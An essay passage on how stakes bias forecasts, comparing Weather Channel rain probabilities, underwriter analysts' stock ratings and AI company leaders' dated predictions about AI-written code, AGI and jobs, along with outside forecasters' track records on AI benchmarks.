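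Some of the bias also appeared in forecasts no human had edited. The company's forecasters rarely changed anything more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts were too wet by 5.2 percentage points on average, the same as the same-day ones. The computer gave a 60% chance of rain in about a quarter of the eight-day forecasts and hardly ever gave 50%. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, explain that the company avoided 50% on purpose because it thought people would take it to mean the forecaster didn't know. So worry about how the audience would see the forecast did distort the numbers, though this was a different worry from the one about picnics.

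The 2011 study covered almost 13 million forecasts at 734 weather stations and included the National Weather Service and CustomWeather, a company that sells forecasts to other businesses. These are the averages for forecasts made one day ahead:

| Forecaster and period | Season | Average stated chance | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | October–March | 22.9% | 21.5% |
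| Weather Channel, 2004–06 | April–September | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | October–March | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Weather Channel, 2008–10 | April–September | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | October–March | 20.1% | 21.8% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | April–September | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| CustomWeather, 2008–10 | October–March | 27.6% | 30.7% |
| CustomWeather, 2008–10 | April–September | 26.0% | 32.4% |

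In 2004–06 the Weather Channel's bias was much larger in the warm months, as the picnic theory predicts. By 2008–10 the bias had almost disappeared in the warm months and had grown in the cold ones. The company presumably still wanted to please its viewers, so its commercial interest alone can't explain the change. A change in software or the different set of places might explain it. In the figures that Bickel and colleagues published separately for California and Nevada, it rained about 16% of the time when the Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance.

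CustomWeather also had customers to please, and its forecasts understated the chance of rain. Its forecasts covered 24 hours and the others' covered 12, so it had more rain to predict. The National Weather Service's forecasts also appear to understate the chance of rain, but its website left out chances of 0% and usually 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%.

The government forecasts were more useful. Compared with always quoting the average frequency of rain, they reduced the Brier score for the next day by 47% in the cold months and 36% in the warm ones. The Weather Channel's forecasts reduced it by 42% and 33%, though in western states it was forecasting a few hours further ahead. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997), an earlier study, compared about a year of government and media forecasts for Oklahoma City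 and found that none was clearly best.

### Banks that rate the shares they sell

The evidence about stock analysts is stronger, partly because their stake is larger and easier to trace. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter manages the sale for a fee. The same bank employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. The company wants favourable ratings, and the bank wants to manage the company's next share sale.

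In 1999 Michaely and Womack reported in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* that analysts who helped bring in underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't. An internal memo at Morgan Stanley proposed a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Analysts' pay also depended on a yearly poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions, which put some pressure in the other direction because it asked about stock picking and earnings estimates.

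An underwriter's analysts might also give better advice than others, since the bank has studied the company closely. Michaely and Womack tested this on 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They compared "buy" recommendations by the lead underwriter's analysts with those by other banks' analysts, and measured each share's return against companies of similar size:

| | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
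|---|---|---|
| Number of "buy" recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Average return in the 30 days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Average return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Average return over the following year | −5.3% | +13.1% |
| Median return over the following year | −11.6% | +3.5% |
| Share that beat similar companies over the year | 41% | 51% |

The average gap after a year was 18.4 percentage points, or 15.5 after allowing for the company's size, its industry and the timing of the recommendation. The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which suggests they were trying to prop up the price. Investors reacted less to their recommendations, but apparently still too much, given how badly the shares then did.

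The last row of the table shows that the other analysts' picks beat similar companies only about half the time. Their advantage came mostly from the size of the gains and losses.

Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, studied banks' potential clients as well as existing ones, and all investment banking services. Analysts whose employers had more to gain gave more favourable ratings, but investors seemed to discount those ratings adequately, and the shares did no worse over the following year. Michaely and Womack, whose findings were less reassuring about investors, studied newly listed companies. These have little public record, so investors may have found it harder to tell when an analyst was exaggerating.

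*Conflict or Credibility* argues that analysts' conflicts of interest benefited the capital markets, because a bank could use a favourable rating to signal good inside news that the company could not publish without risking a lawsuit. If so, shares recommended by their own underwriters should have done well afterwards, but they didn't in Michaely and Womack's sample.

### Companies that choose a bank because it likes them

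Suppose five banks sincerely disagree about what a company is worth, and the company hires the one with the highest estimate. That bank's analyst will probably be too optimistic, since the highest of five guesses is usually too high, and will keep recommending the shares in good faith. The ratings would then look biased even if nobody had changed their opinion to win a fee.

Michaely and Womack could not rule this out, but they did show that the problem was not a few banks with bad analysts. Of the 14 banks they compared, 12 did better when they recommended other banks' clients than their own. If the client relationship made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. But each bank might sincerely overrate the companies that had picked it, so the comparison doesn't establish motive.

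They therefore sent their results to 31 people in the business and asked whether honest over-optimism or strategic favouritism explained them. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose favouritism, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking and had some reason to prefer the innocent answer. The replies show what insiders believed about their industry, but many of them would have read the same newspaper stories about it.

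O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005) used a better test, measuring how quickly analysts changed their ratings. A company can choose a bank whose analyst already likes it, but an analyst who sincerely likes a company should still react to bad news about as fast as anyone else. The banks' own analysts were slower than others to downgrade the banks' clients and faster to upgrade them from "hold". The choice of bank alone does not easily explain this, although analysts who like a company may also be slow to notice its problems.

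Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006) examined more than 16,000 sales of shares and bonds and found no evidence that aggressive recommendations helped a bank win the business. Analysts may have made such recommendations because their bosses thought they would bring in fees.

### Promotion for optimists

Optimism could help an analyst's career. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000 and recorded who moved to a more prestigious firm and who moved to a less prestigious one. They had no salary data, so they used these moves as a measure of reward.

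Extremely accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were 62% more likely to move down. Among equally accurate analysts, those whose earnings forecasts were mostly above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. These are relative changes, so if an analyst normally had a 2% chance of moving up in a year, optimism would raise it to 3.8%. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more for analysts who covered their own firm's underwriting clients. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

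An industry can become biased this way without anyone lying. If firms hire and promote people who are naturally hopeful about share prices, the best-known analysts will be sincere optimists, and asking them whether they believe their forecasts won't reveal the bias.

### Telling sincere optimism from strategic optimism

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, separated the two by comparing analysts' recommendations on a company, such as "buy" or "hold", with their forecasts of its earnings. Small investors tend to take the recommendations at face value, while professional investors follow the forecasts more closely. The company's results soon show whether a forecast was right. Managers like a generous recommendation but often prefer a low earnings forecast, because they can then announce that they have beaten it.

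An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both share recommendations and earnings forecasts. One who tailors them to different audiences will recommend the shares warmly but forecast the earnings cautiously. Malmendier and Shanthikumar often found the second pattern, and it was more common where analysts had more to gain, for example when their bank had underwritten the company's shares.

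A single mismatch can be innocent, since an analyst may expect a poor year but think the shares are cheap. But that would not explain why mismatches are more common among analysts with a larger stake. The test can also miss insincerity, because an analyst who deliberately exaggerated both opinions would look sincere.

Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who did this made less accurate earnings forecasts for the companies concerned, but were more likely to keep their jobs or avoid demotion. Ke and Yu (2006) studied analysts who forecast high earnings early and low earnings just before the company announced its results. These analysts were more accurate and less likely to be fired, apparently because grateful managers gave them better information. This held whether or not the analyst's firm had an investment banking business, so ending banking fees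 would not remove every stake.

Analysts also have a stake in selling to the public. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) describes earlier research in which analysts issued overly optimistic recommendations to get small investors to trade, while privately giving fund managers useful information.

### After the Global Settlement

In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which analysts at Merrill Lynch ridiculed shares the firm was recommending to the public. In April 2003 ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in the Global Settlement with American regulators, and two more joined in 2004. The banks had to separate their analysts from their investment bankers, stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay, and supply customers with research from independent firms. New stock exchange and industry rules had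 imposed similar restrictions in 2002.

Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman (2006) found that "buy" ratings fell from about three-quarters of the total in mid-2000 to about two-fifths in mid-2003. Share prices also collapsed in those years, which may have made analysts more pessimistic even without new rules.

Comparing analysts with and without a stake avoids this problem, since both groups lived through the same crash. Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009) found that after the reforms, analysts at a company's own bank were no longer more likely than others to rate it favourably, but were still more reluctant to rate it unfavourably. "Buy" ratings became rarer and more informative to investors, while "hold" and "sell" ratings became more common and less informative. The rules therefore removed much of the measurable favouritism, which is further evidence that the stake had caused it.

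### When advisers admit to a stake

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effect of advisers disclosing what they stand to gain, in an experiment with 147 people. Estimators guessed how much money was in jars of coins after a brief look from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jars properly and sent the estimators a suggestion.

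Advisers who earned more when the estimator guessed accurately suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the estimator guessed high suggested about $20. A third group also gained from high guesses, but their estimators knew this, and these advisers suggested about $24.

Estimators who knew about the adviser's stake discounted the advice more, but by less than the $4 that disclosure had added to it. Their guesses were less accurate, and the advisers made more money. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Others may have felt that a biased suggestion was fair once they had given a warning.

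The same researchers found a similar effect in 2011 when people estimated house prices. But in an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters (2013), disclosure neither helped nor hurt. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and many who knew they would have to disclose it turned it down. In all of these experiments, strangers advised each other for small sums. An adviser who expects to meet the same customer next year has more reason to be careful, so the results don't show that disclosure usually backfires. They are still a good reason not to assume that disclosing a stake removes the bias it causes.

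### How large the effects are, and where they stop applying

In share recommendations, a stake went with a difference of 15 to 18 percentage points in a year's return. In the coin experiment, a stake raised the figure advisers gave by about a fifth, and by nearly half when they disclosed the stake. When The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it overstated the chance almost fourfold, but its average overstatement was only about 5 percentage points, and the stake may not have caused much of that. These figures vary too much, and depend too much on details such as a piece of software, for any one of them to serve as a standard discount in other fields.

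Most of the conditions that made these measurements possible are also missing for rare dangers. If a forecaster says 20% and the true frequency is 5.5%, about 30 independent forecasts are enough for the gap to exceed two standard errors. If a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2% chance each year and the true chance is 1%, the same test takes nearly 800 years. An event that has never happened has no past frequency to compare with the forecast, and even forecasters with no stake may disagree about its probability by a factor of a hundred.

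Weather and stock forecasts can also be checked sooner than warnings of distant disasters. The Weather Channel's staff could check their forecasts every evening, and money managers could see which analysts had cost them money, but someone who warns of a disaster in twenty years may have retired before anyone can check. Warnings are also harder to check because they sometimes prevent the disaster, while a weather forecast has no effect on the rain.

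Malmendier and Shanthikumar's comparison is the easiest of these methods to use elsewhere because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. It only requires the same forecaster to address the same risk in front of two audiences that reward different answers, such as customers and investors. If the two statements conflict in a way that benefits the forecaster, there is reason to suspect strategic distortion, even if nobody will know for decades which statement was closer to the truth.

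## What AI company leaders predicted about AI's abilities

Warnings of rare disasters can take decades to check, but AI company leaders also predict what AI will be able to do within months or a few years, and several of those deadlines have passed. These leaders have a large stake in being believed because they need investors to pay for models that don't exist yet. They also see unreleased models and internal figures that outsiders can't, so their forecasts may be better informed than anyone else's.

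### Eleven forecasts

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements, six of them by Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. The list leaves out any predictions he got right, so it can make him look foolish without showing how often he is wrong.

The table below lists public forecasts made before 2026 by people who run an AI company or have helped found one. Each forecast gave a date by which AI would do something. Forecasts were included regardless of whether they came true, but all are well known, so spectacular failures may still be over-represented. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do practically any mental task a person can.

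| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg (DeepMind), December 2009 | Human-level AGI, most likely in 2025, with a 90% range of 2018–2036 | 2036 | Open | None yet |
| Legg, December 2011 | A "proto-AGI" that learns basic vision, hearing, movement and language | End of 2019 | Nearest match came in 2022 | Too early |
| Elon Musk (Tesla), April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Tesla had none | Too early |
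| Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), 2023 | AGI within five to ten years | 2028–2033 | Open | None yet |
| Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Did not happen | Too early |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly true, in software | Unclear |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | About 50% at Anthropic in October 2025 | Too early |
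| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too early |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields (70–80% confidence) | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open | None yet |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | 2030 | Open | None yet |
| Altman and OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | None, by OpenAI's measure |

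The exact words matter because press reports often drop the hedges. Altman wrote that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, "may" join the workforce in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025). NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quoted him correctly but also reported that they "will". In a public interview in March 2025, Amodei said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). A photo caption in Fortune (2025) repeated the forecast without the hedge.

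Strictly speaking, a forecast that something may happen can't be wrong. The table lists Amodei's forecast that AI may write essentially all code as too early because this didn't happen on time, but the error is milder than in his 90% forecast, which he said he thought would come true. Altman's forecast also has no threshold for how much agents had to change a company's output, so nobody can determine whether it came true.

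The exact wording of Hassabis's forecast and of Musk's from 2024 is less certain, because both come from Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, which summarises statements instead of quoting them. Its next entry for Musk, from November 2024, is a forecast of AGI by 2026, a deadline less than a month away. Longterm Wiki's *Elon Musk* counts at least 15 forecasts about self-driving cars that he missed by six years or more.

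### What "90% of the code" could mean

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by 10 September at the latest. He was answering a question about jobs and did not say whose code he meant. Fortune took him to mean everyone's code. In October 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, checked the forecast on the charitable assumption that he meant Anthropic's own code.

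Even for one company, the answer depends on what counts. Merged code is code that joins the company's shared software. Engineers also write scripts that they run once and throw away. These are the shares for different readings:

| Which code | AI's share near the deadline | Latest share | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code at most businesses | 20–40% (January 2026) | No newer figure | Press estimate |
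| New code at Google | 50% (autumn 2025) | 75% (April 2026) | Google |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% (October 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Outside estimate, then Anthropic |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% (October 2025) | No newer figure | Outside estimate |
| Merged code from some Anthropic teams | About 90% (October 2025) | No newer figure | Outside estimate and Amodei |

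The estimate for most businesses is from Fortune (2026), and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reported Google's figures. Redwood Research made the outside estimates for Anthropic, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

Amodei's forecast came true on time only for a minority of teams at one company, unless perhaps the count includes throwaway scripts. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic would presumably have written "more than 90%" if it could, so Amodei was at least eight months too early for merged code. OpenAI's president, cited in *RSI Is the New AGI*, put OpenAI at a similar level in April 2026.

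Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. That gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50%, though a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy.

The best independent measurement dates from before the forecast. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to tell human code from AI code. For the human examples, they used mostly functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from 2018, before AI could write good ones. For the AI examples, they had one AI model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description. They then ran the classifier on code programmers had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing software. By December 2024, AI was writing about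 30% of American programmers' functions in the language Python, and about 12% of Chinese programmers'.

Amodei's forecast for all code therefore required the American share to triple in nine months, and other countries to catch up. No outside group seems to have repeated the measurement at the deadline. Amplifying (2026) sampled 600 proposed changes to public software on GitHub in August 2026 and found visible signs of an AI agent in 21%. The 21% is a minimum, since programmers can paste in AI-written code without leaving a sign.

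Just after the deadline, The Information tried a less scientific test by asking Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that people put into use. Those figures came from industry surveys, so the grade depends on how accurate the surveys are.

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code. Redwood Research estimates that the share had risen to about 50% by October. If that is right, someone who had forecast 10% for the autumn would have been 40 percentage points too low, an error as large as Amodei's in the other direction.

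The starting figure looks too low, however. It would be strange if Anthropic's engineers had used AI only a tenth as much as ordinary American programmers on GitHub. Anthropic says that its engineers used to copy and paste Claude's suggestions, and the early figure probably leaves out much of that code. So some of the rise may come from a change in how code reached the shared software rather than from Claude writing more of it.

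### What Amodei said afterwards

In September 2025 Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. A month later he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he replied that it was true on many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research, which quotes both statements, faults him for not clearly correcting the record after journalists reported the stronger claim.

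In early 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places" (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He dated the forecast to eight or nine months earlier, although more than ten had passed. The slip is probably innocent, but it makes the forecast look closer to the outcome than it was.

Amodei also told Patel that people had misunderstood his prediction. He described a scale that starts with AI writing 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next, AI does 90% of a software engineer's present tasks, including testing and writing memos, and then all of them. Demand for engineers falls by 90% only after that. This is a fair answer to critics who thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic still employed engineers. It doesn't defend the forecast's timing, because writing lines of code is the easiest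 step on his scale.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much faster people work. In October 2025 Amodei said the teams were roughly ten times as productive as before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, whereas Redwood Research guessed that their productivity had less than doubled. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that AI let them produce four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The published version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates a gain of 3.6% for programmers on GitHub.

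### When the company holds the only figures

Most of the recent figures for testing AI companies' forecasts come from the companies themselves. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports a range of 70% to 90% from a company spokesperson. Both statements describe the same company in the same month, and outsiders cannot check either. The Decoder's article on Anthropic's later report had "over 90" in its headline and "more than 80 percent" in its text.

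OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern shows the problem more clearly. In October 2025, Altman set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). The Information described the first system as one that could do AI research at an intern's level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements".

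OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published a good deal of evidence, reporting that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work, and that agents' success rates had generally risen since January. But a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

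Human interns need help too, so the claim is reasonable under OpenAI's definition. It would be much weaker if the definition required the system to finish a three-day task alone. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, so the figure doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose results it could determine.

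Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern,' and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Kaspersky and Forrester also graded themselves, but anyone could look up whether a presidential debate had covered cybersecurity, while only OpenAI can see its agents' work. A company that settles on its definition when it announces the result can choose one that its system already meets.

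A company can also change the outcome it predicts. Meta expects 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they submit in 2026. A target like this raises the share of AI-written code even if engineers could have written some of it faster without AI. Redwood Research suspects that something similar was raising Anthropic's share, because staff were using AI as much as possible to learn how to use it and to test the company's own product.

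The companies' formal publications have been more careful than their leaders' remarks. *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Redwood Research says it believes precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, because they go through more checks before publication. It wants Anthropic to use the cards to publish the share of code written by AI and the method for measuring it. It would be better still if an outside auditor measured that share, using a definition fixed in advance.

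### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Retellings have made the forecast broader. AI Productivity's *The Growing Gap Between AI CEO Claims and What the Models Actually Do* gives it as up to half of white-collar jobs, which would include experienced staff. The forecast period runs until May 2030, so the forecast is unresolved.

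The evidence for this prediction comes mostly from software. Nolan reports that openings for junior software engineers have declined as the amount of AI-written code has grown. *Who is using AI to code?* found that AI seems to benefit experienced programmers, which could make companies less keen to hire beginners.

But Nolan adds that the link between the two is not definitive and that other factors are affecting these jobs. Fewer openings also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, and junior programmers are only one kind of entry-level office worker. The Claude Code team, whose leader no longer writes code by hand, was still hiring in January 2026, though it wanted mostly generalists.

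Amodei has argued that companies need "just as many software engineers", or more, when AI writes 90% of the code. This is consistent with his forecast, because he also expects AI to take over the engineers' remaining tasks eventually. But it means heavy use of AI in a job is not yet evidence that the job is disappearing.

The forecast will be hard to judge even in 2030, because "could" gives no probability and "entry-level" has no agreed definition. A checkable version might be that the number of Americans under 25 in office jobs will be at most half of what it was in May 2025. Checking this would still require a comparison with other young workers to allow for a recession.

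### A forecast from before the money

Legg's AGI forecast is a useful test of whether money drives such predictions, because he made it before he had a company. In December 2009 he was a researcher in London, and DeepMind was founded the following year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. When he worked out his probabilities more carefully, 2025 was still the most likely single year, but the average was 2028 because he gave some weight to much later dates.

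He argued that computers would soon be powerful enough and that the remaining problem was to find the right algorithms. He extended a fifty-year trend in computing power to predict that the fastest supercomputer would do about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. The fastest in 2020, Japan's Fugaku, ran at a little under half that speed, and an American machine exceeded 10^18 in 2022. That is very accurate for a forecast of several hundredfold growth over a decade.

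Legg's argument about algorithms was more speculative. He guessed that machine learning would produce something that could do the job of the brain's cortex within about ten years, and named several techniques that might lead to it. He was right about the direction, but today's language models use a design that nobody had invented in 2009.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, thought Legg was overconfident. Shulman argued that other people with similar expertise disagreed with Legg, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong to justify a 90% range of only 18 years. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias". His range was much wider in 2011, when he gave a 50% chance by 2028, in an interview that TIME mentions, and a 90% chance by 2050.

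Legg's predicted date has hardly moved since, although his commercial stake has grown enormously. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the industry now spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a forecast very close to his original one. He chose that date before he had a commercial interest, so the interest can't have produced it.

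It could have kept him from changing it, though, and the target may have shifted. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which includes abilities such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years later. His forecast is unchanged if "human-level" meant minimal AGI in 2009, but his date has slipped to the early 2030s if the term meant full AGI.

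He was less accurate on a shorter-term forecast. In December 2011, by then at DeepMind, he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years that would learn to see, hear, move and use language. The closest match was DeepMind's Gato, a single system that could caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm. It appeared in 2022, more than two years late, and did not process sound.

Legg is also one of many people who have made such predictions. For decades, forecasters have placed AGI 15 to 25 years away, so some were bound to pick a date that looks good in 2026. People remember the ones who went on to found famous companies.

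### Stake, knowledge or temperament

All five clear errors in the table are predictions that were too early. Errors in that direction help a company raise money, but the pattern is partly an effect of checking now. If someone predicts AGI for 2025 and it doesn't arrive, the error is clear by 2026, whereas a prediction of 2060 could be thirty years too late and nobody would know until AGI arrived.

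Some predictions of events that have since happened were too late. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought that AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Amodei's prediction about code was months too early, while the researchers' was about three years too late. The questions were different, but this suggests that people inside the companies knew something useful. Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that AI would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. The prediction was right, though he was recalling it after it had come true.

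The leaders' forecasts differ too much for their commercial stake to explain them all. Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei expected it to beat people at "almost everything" by 2027, and Altman has named 2030, according to Fortune. In 2023, Hassabis gave a range that ran to 2033. All four need investors and customers, so something else must explain most of the eight-year gap. Temperament could plausibly explain Musk's forecast, since he kept predicting that self-driving cars were near after his earlier dates had passed. Hassabis has been steadier, and his more recent estimate of about a 50% chance by 2030 still fits his 2023 range.

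Temperament and stake are also hard to separate, because people who expect AGI soon are probably the most likely to start a company to build it. Companies going public may similarly choose the bank that already thinks most highly of them. Legg had settled on a date for AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei has said he left OpenAI to found Anthropic partly because he expected AI to keep improving as companies spent more on computing power. Investors then give the most money to the founders who convince them. The heads of large AI companies would therefore be unusually optimistic as a group even if they were all sincere.

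Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared what individual stock analysts told different audiences, and the same method can be tried on Amodei. In January 2026 he told business and political leaders at Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. A few weeks later he gave a longer forecast to Patel, whose audience is more technical and has fewer potential customers, saying that AI would be able to do end-to-end coding in one or two years.

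The two statements are compatible, since "might" allows an earlier date than a firm expectation does, and "most" of the work is less than all of it. Two remarks are also far too few to show a habit. Both forecasts can be checked soon, since the period for the Davos forecast ends in January 2027 and the period for the one made to Patel ends in early 2028.

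## Forecasts of AI progress by people outside the companies

If the need to raise money made AI company leaders predict progress too early, people with less to gain should have done better. Since 2022, several groups of outsiders have put dates and probabilities on what AI would be able to do, and we now know the outcomes of many of those forecasts. The outsiders were often wrong too, mostly because they expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

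### A gold medal at 2.3%

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast developments in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier contests about world politics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

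Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. One was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The other three were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened:

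| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent errors would be, because the same models improved on all four tests. One unexpected advance in language models could have produced every result in the table. Still, the superforecasters did worst, even though they had the best track record and no AI product to sell.

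The same superforecasters and specialists were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and specialists 600,000. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People who work closely with a technology may expect more of it whether or not they own shares in it.

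Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. The White Hat tournament on cybersecurity also had many such questions, but its forecasters probably overestimated dramatic events, so disinterested people don't always err towards caution.

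### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs the FrontierMath test, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The respondents came mainly from AI Digest's newsletter and social media followers, and most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Some may have worked for AI companies. The rest had no revenue at stake, but many had probably told their friends and colleagues that AI was moving fast.

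| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
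| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

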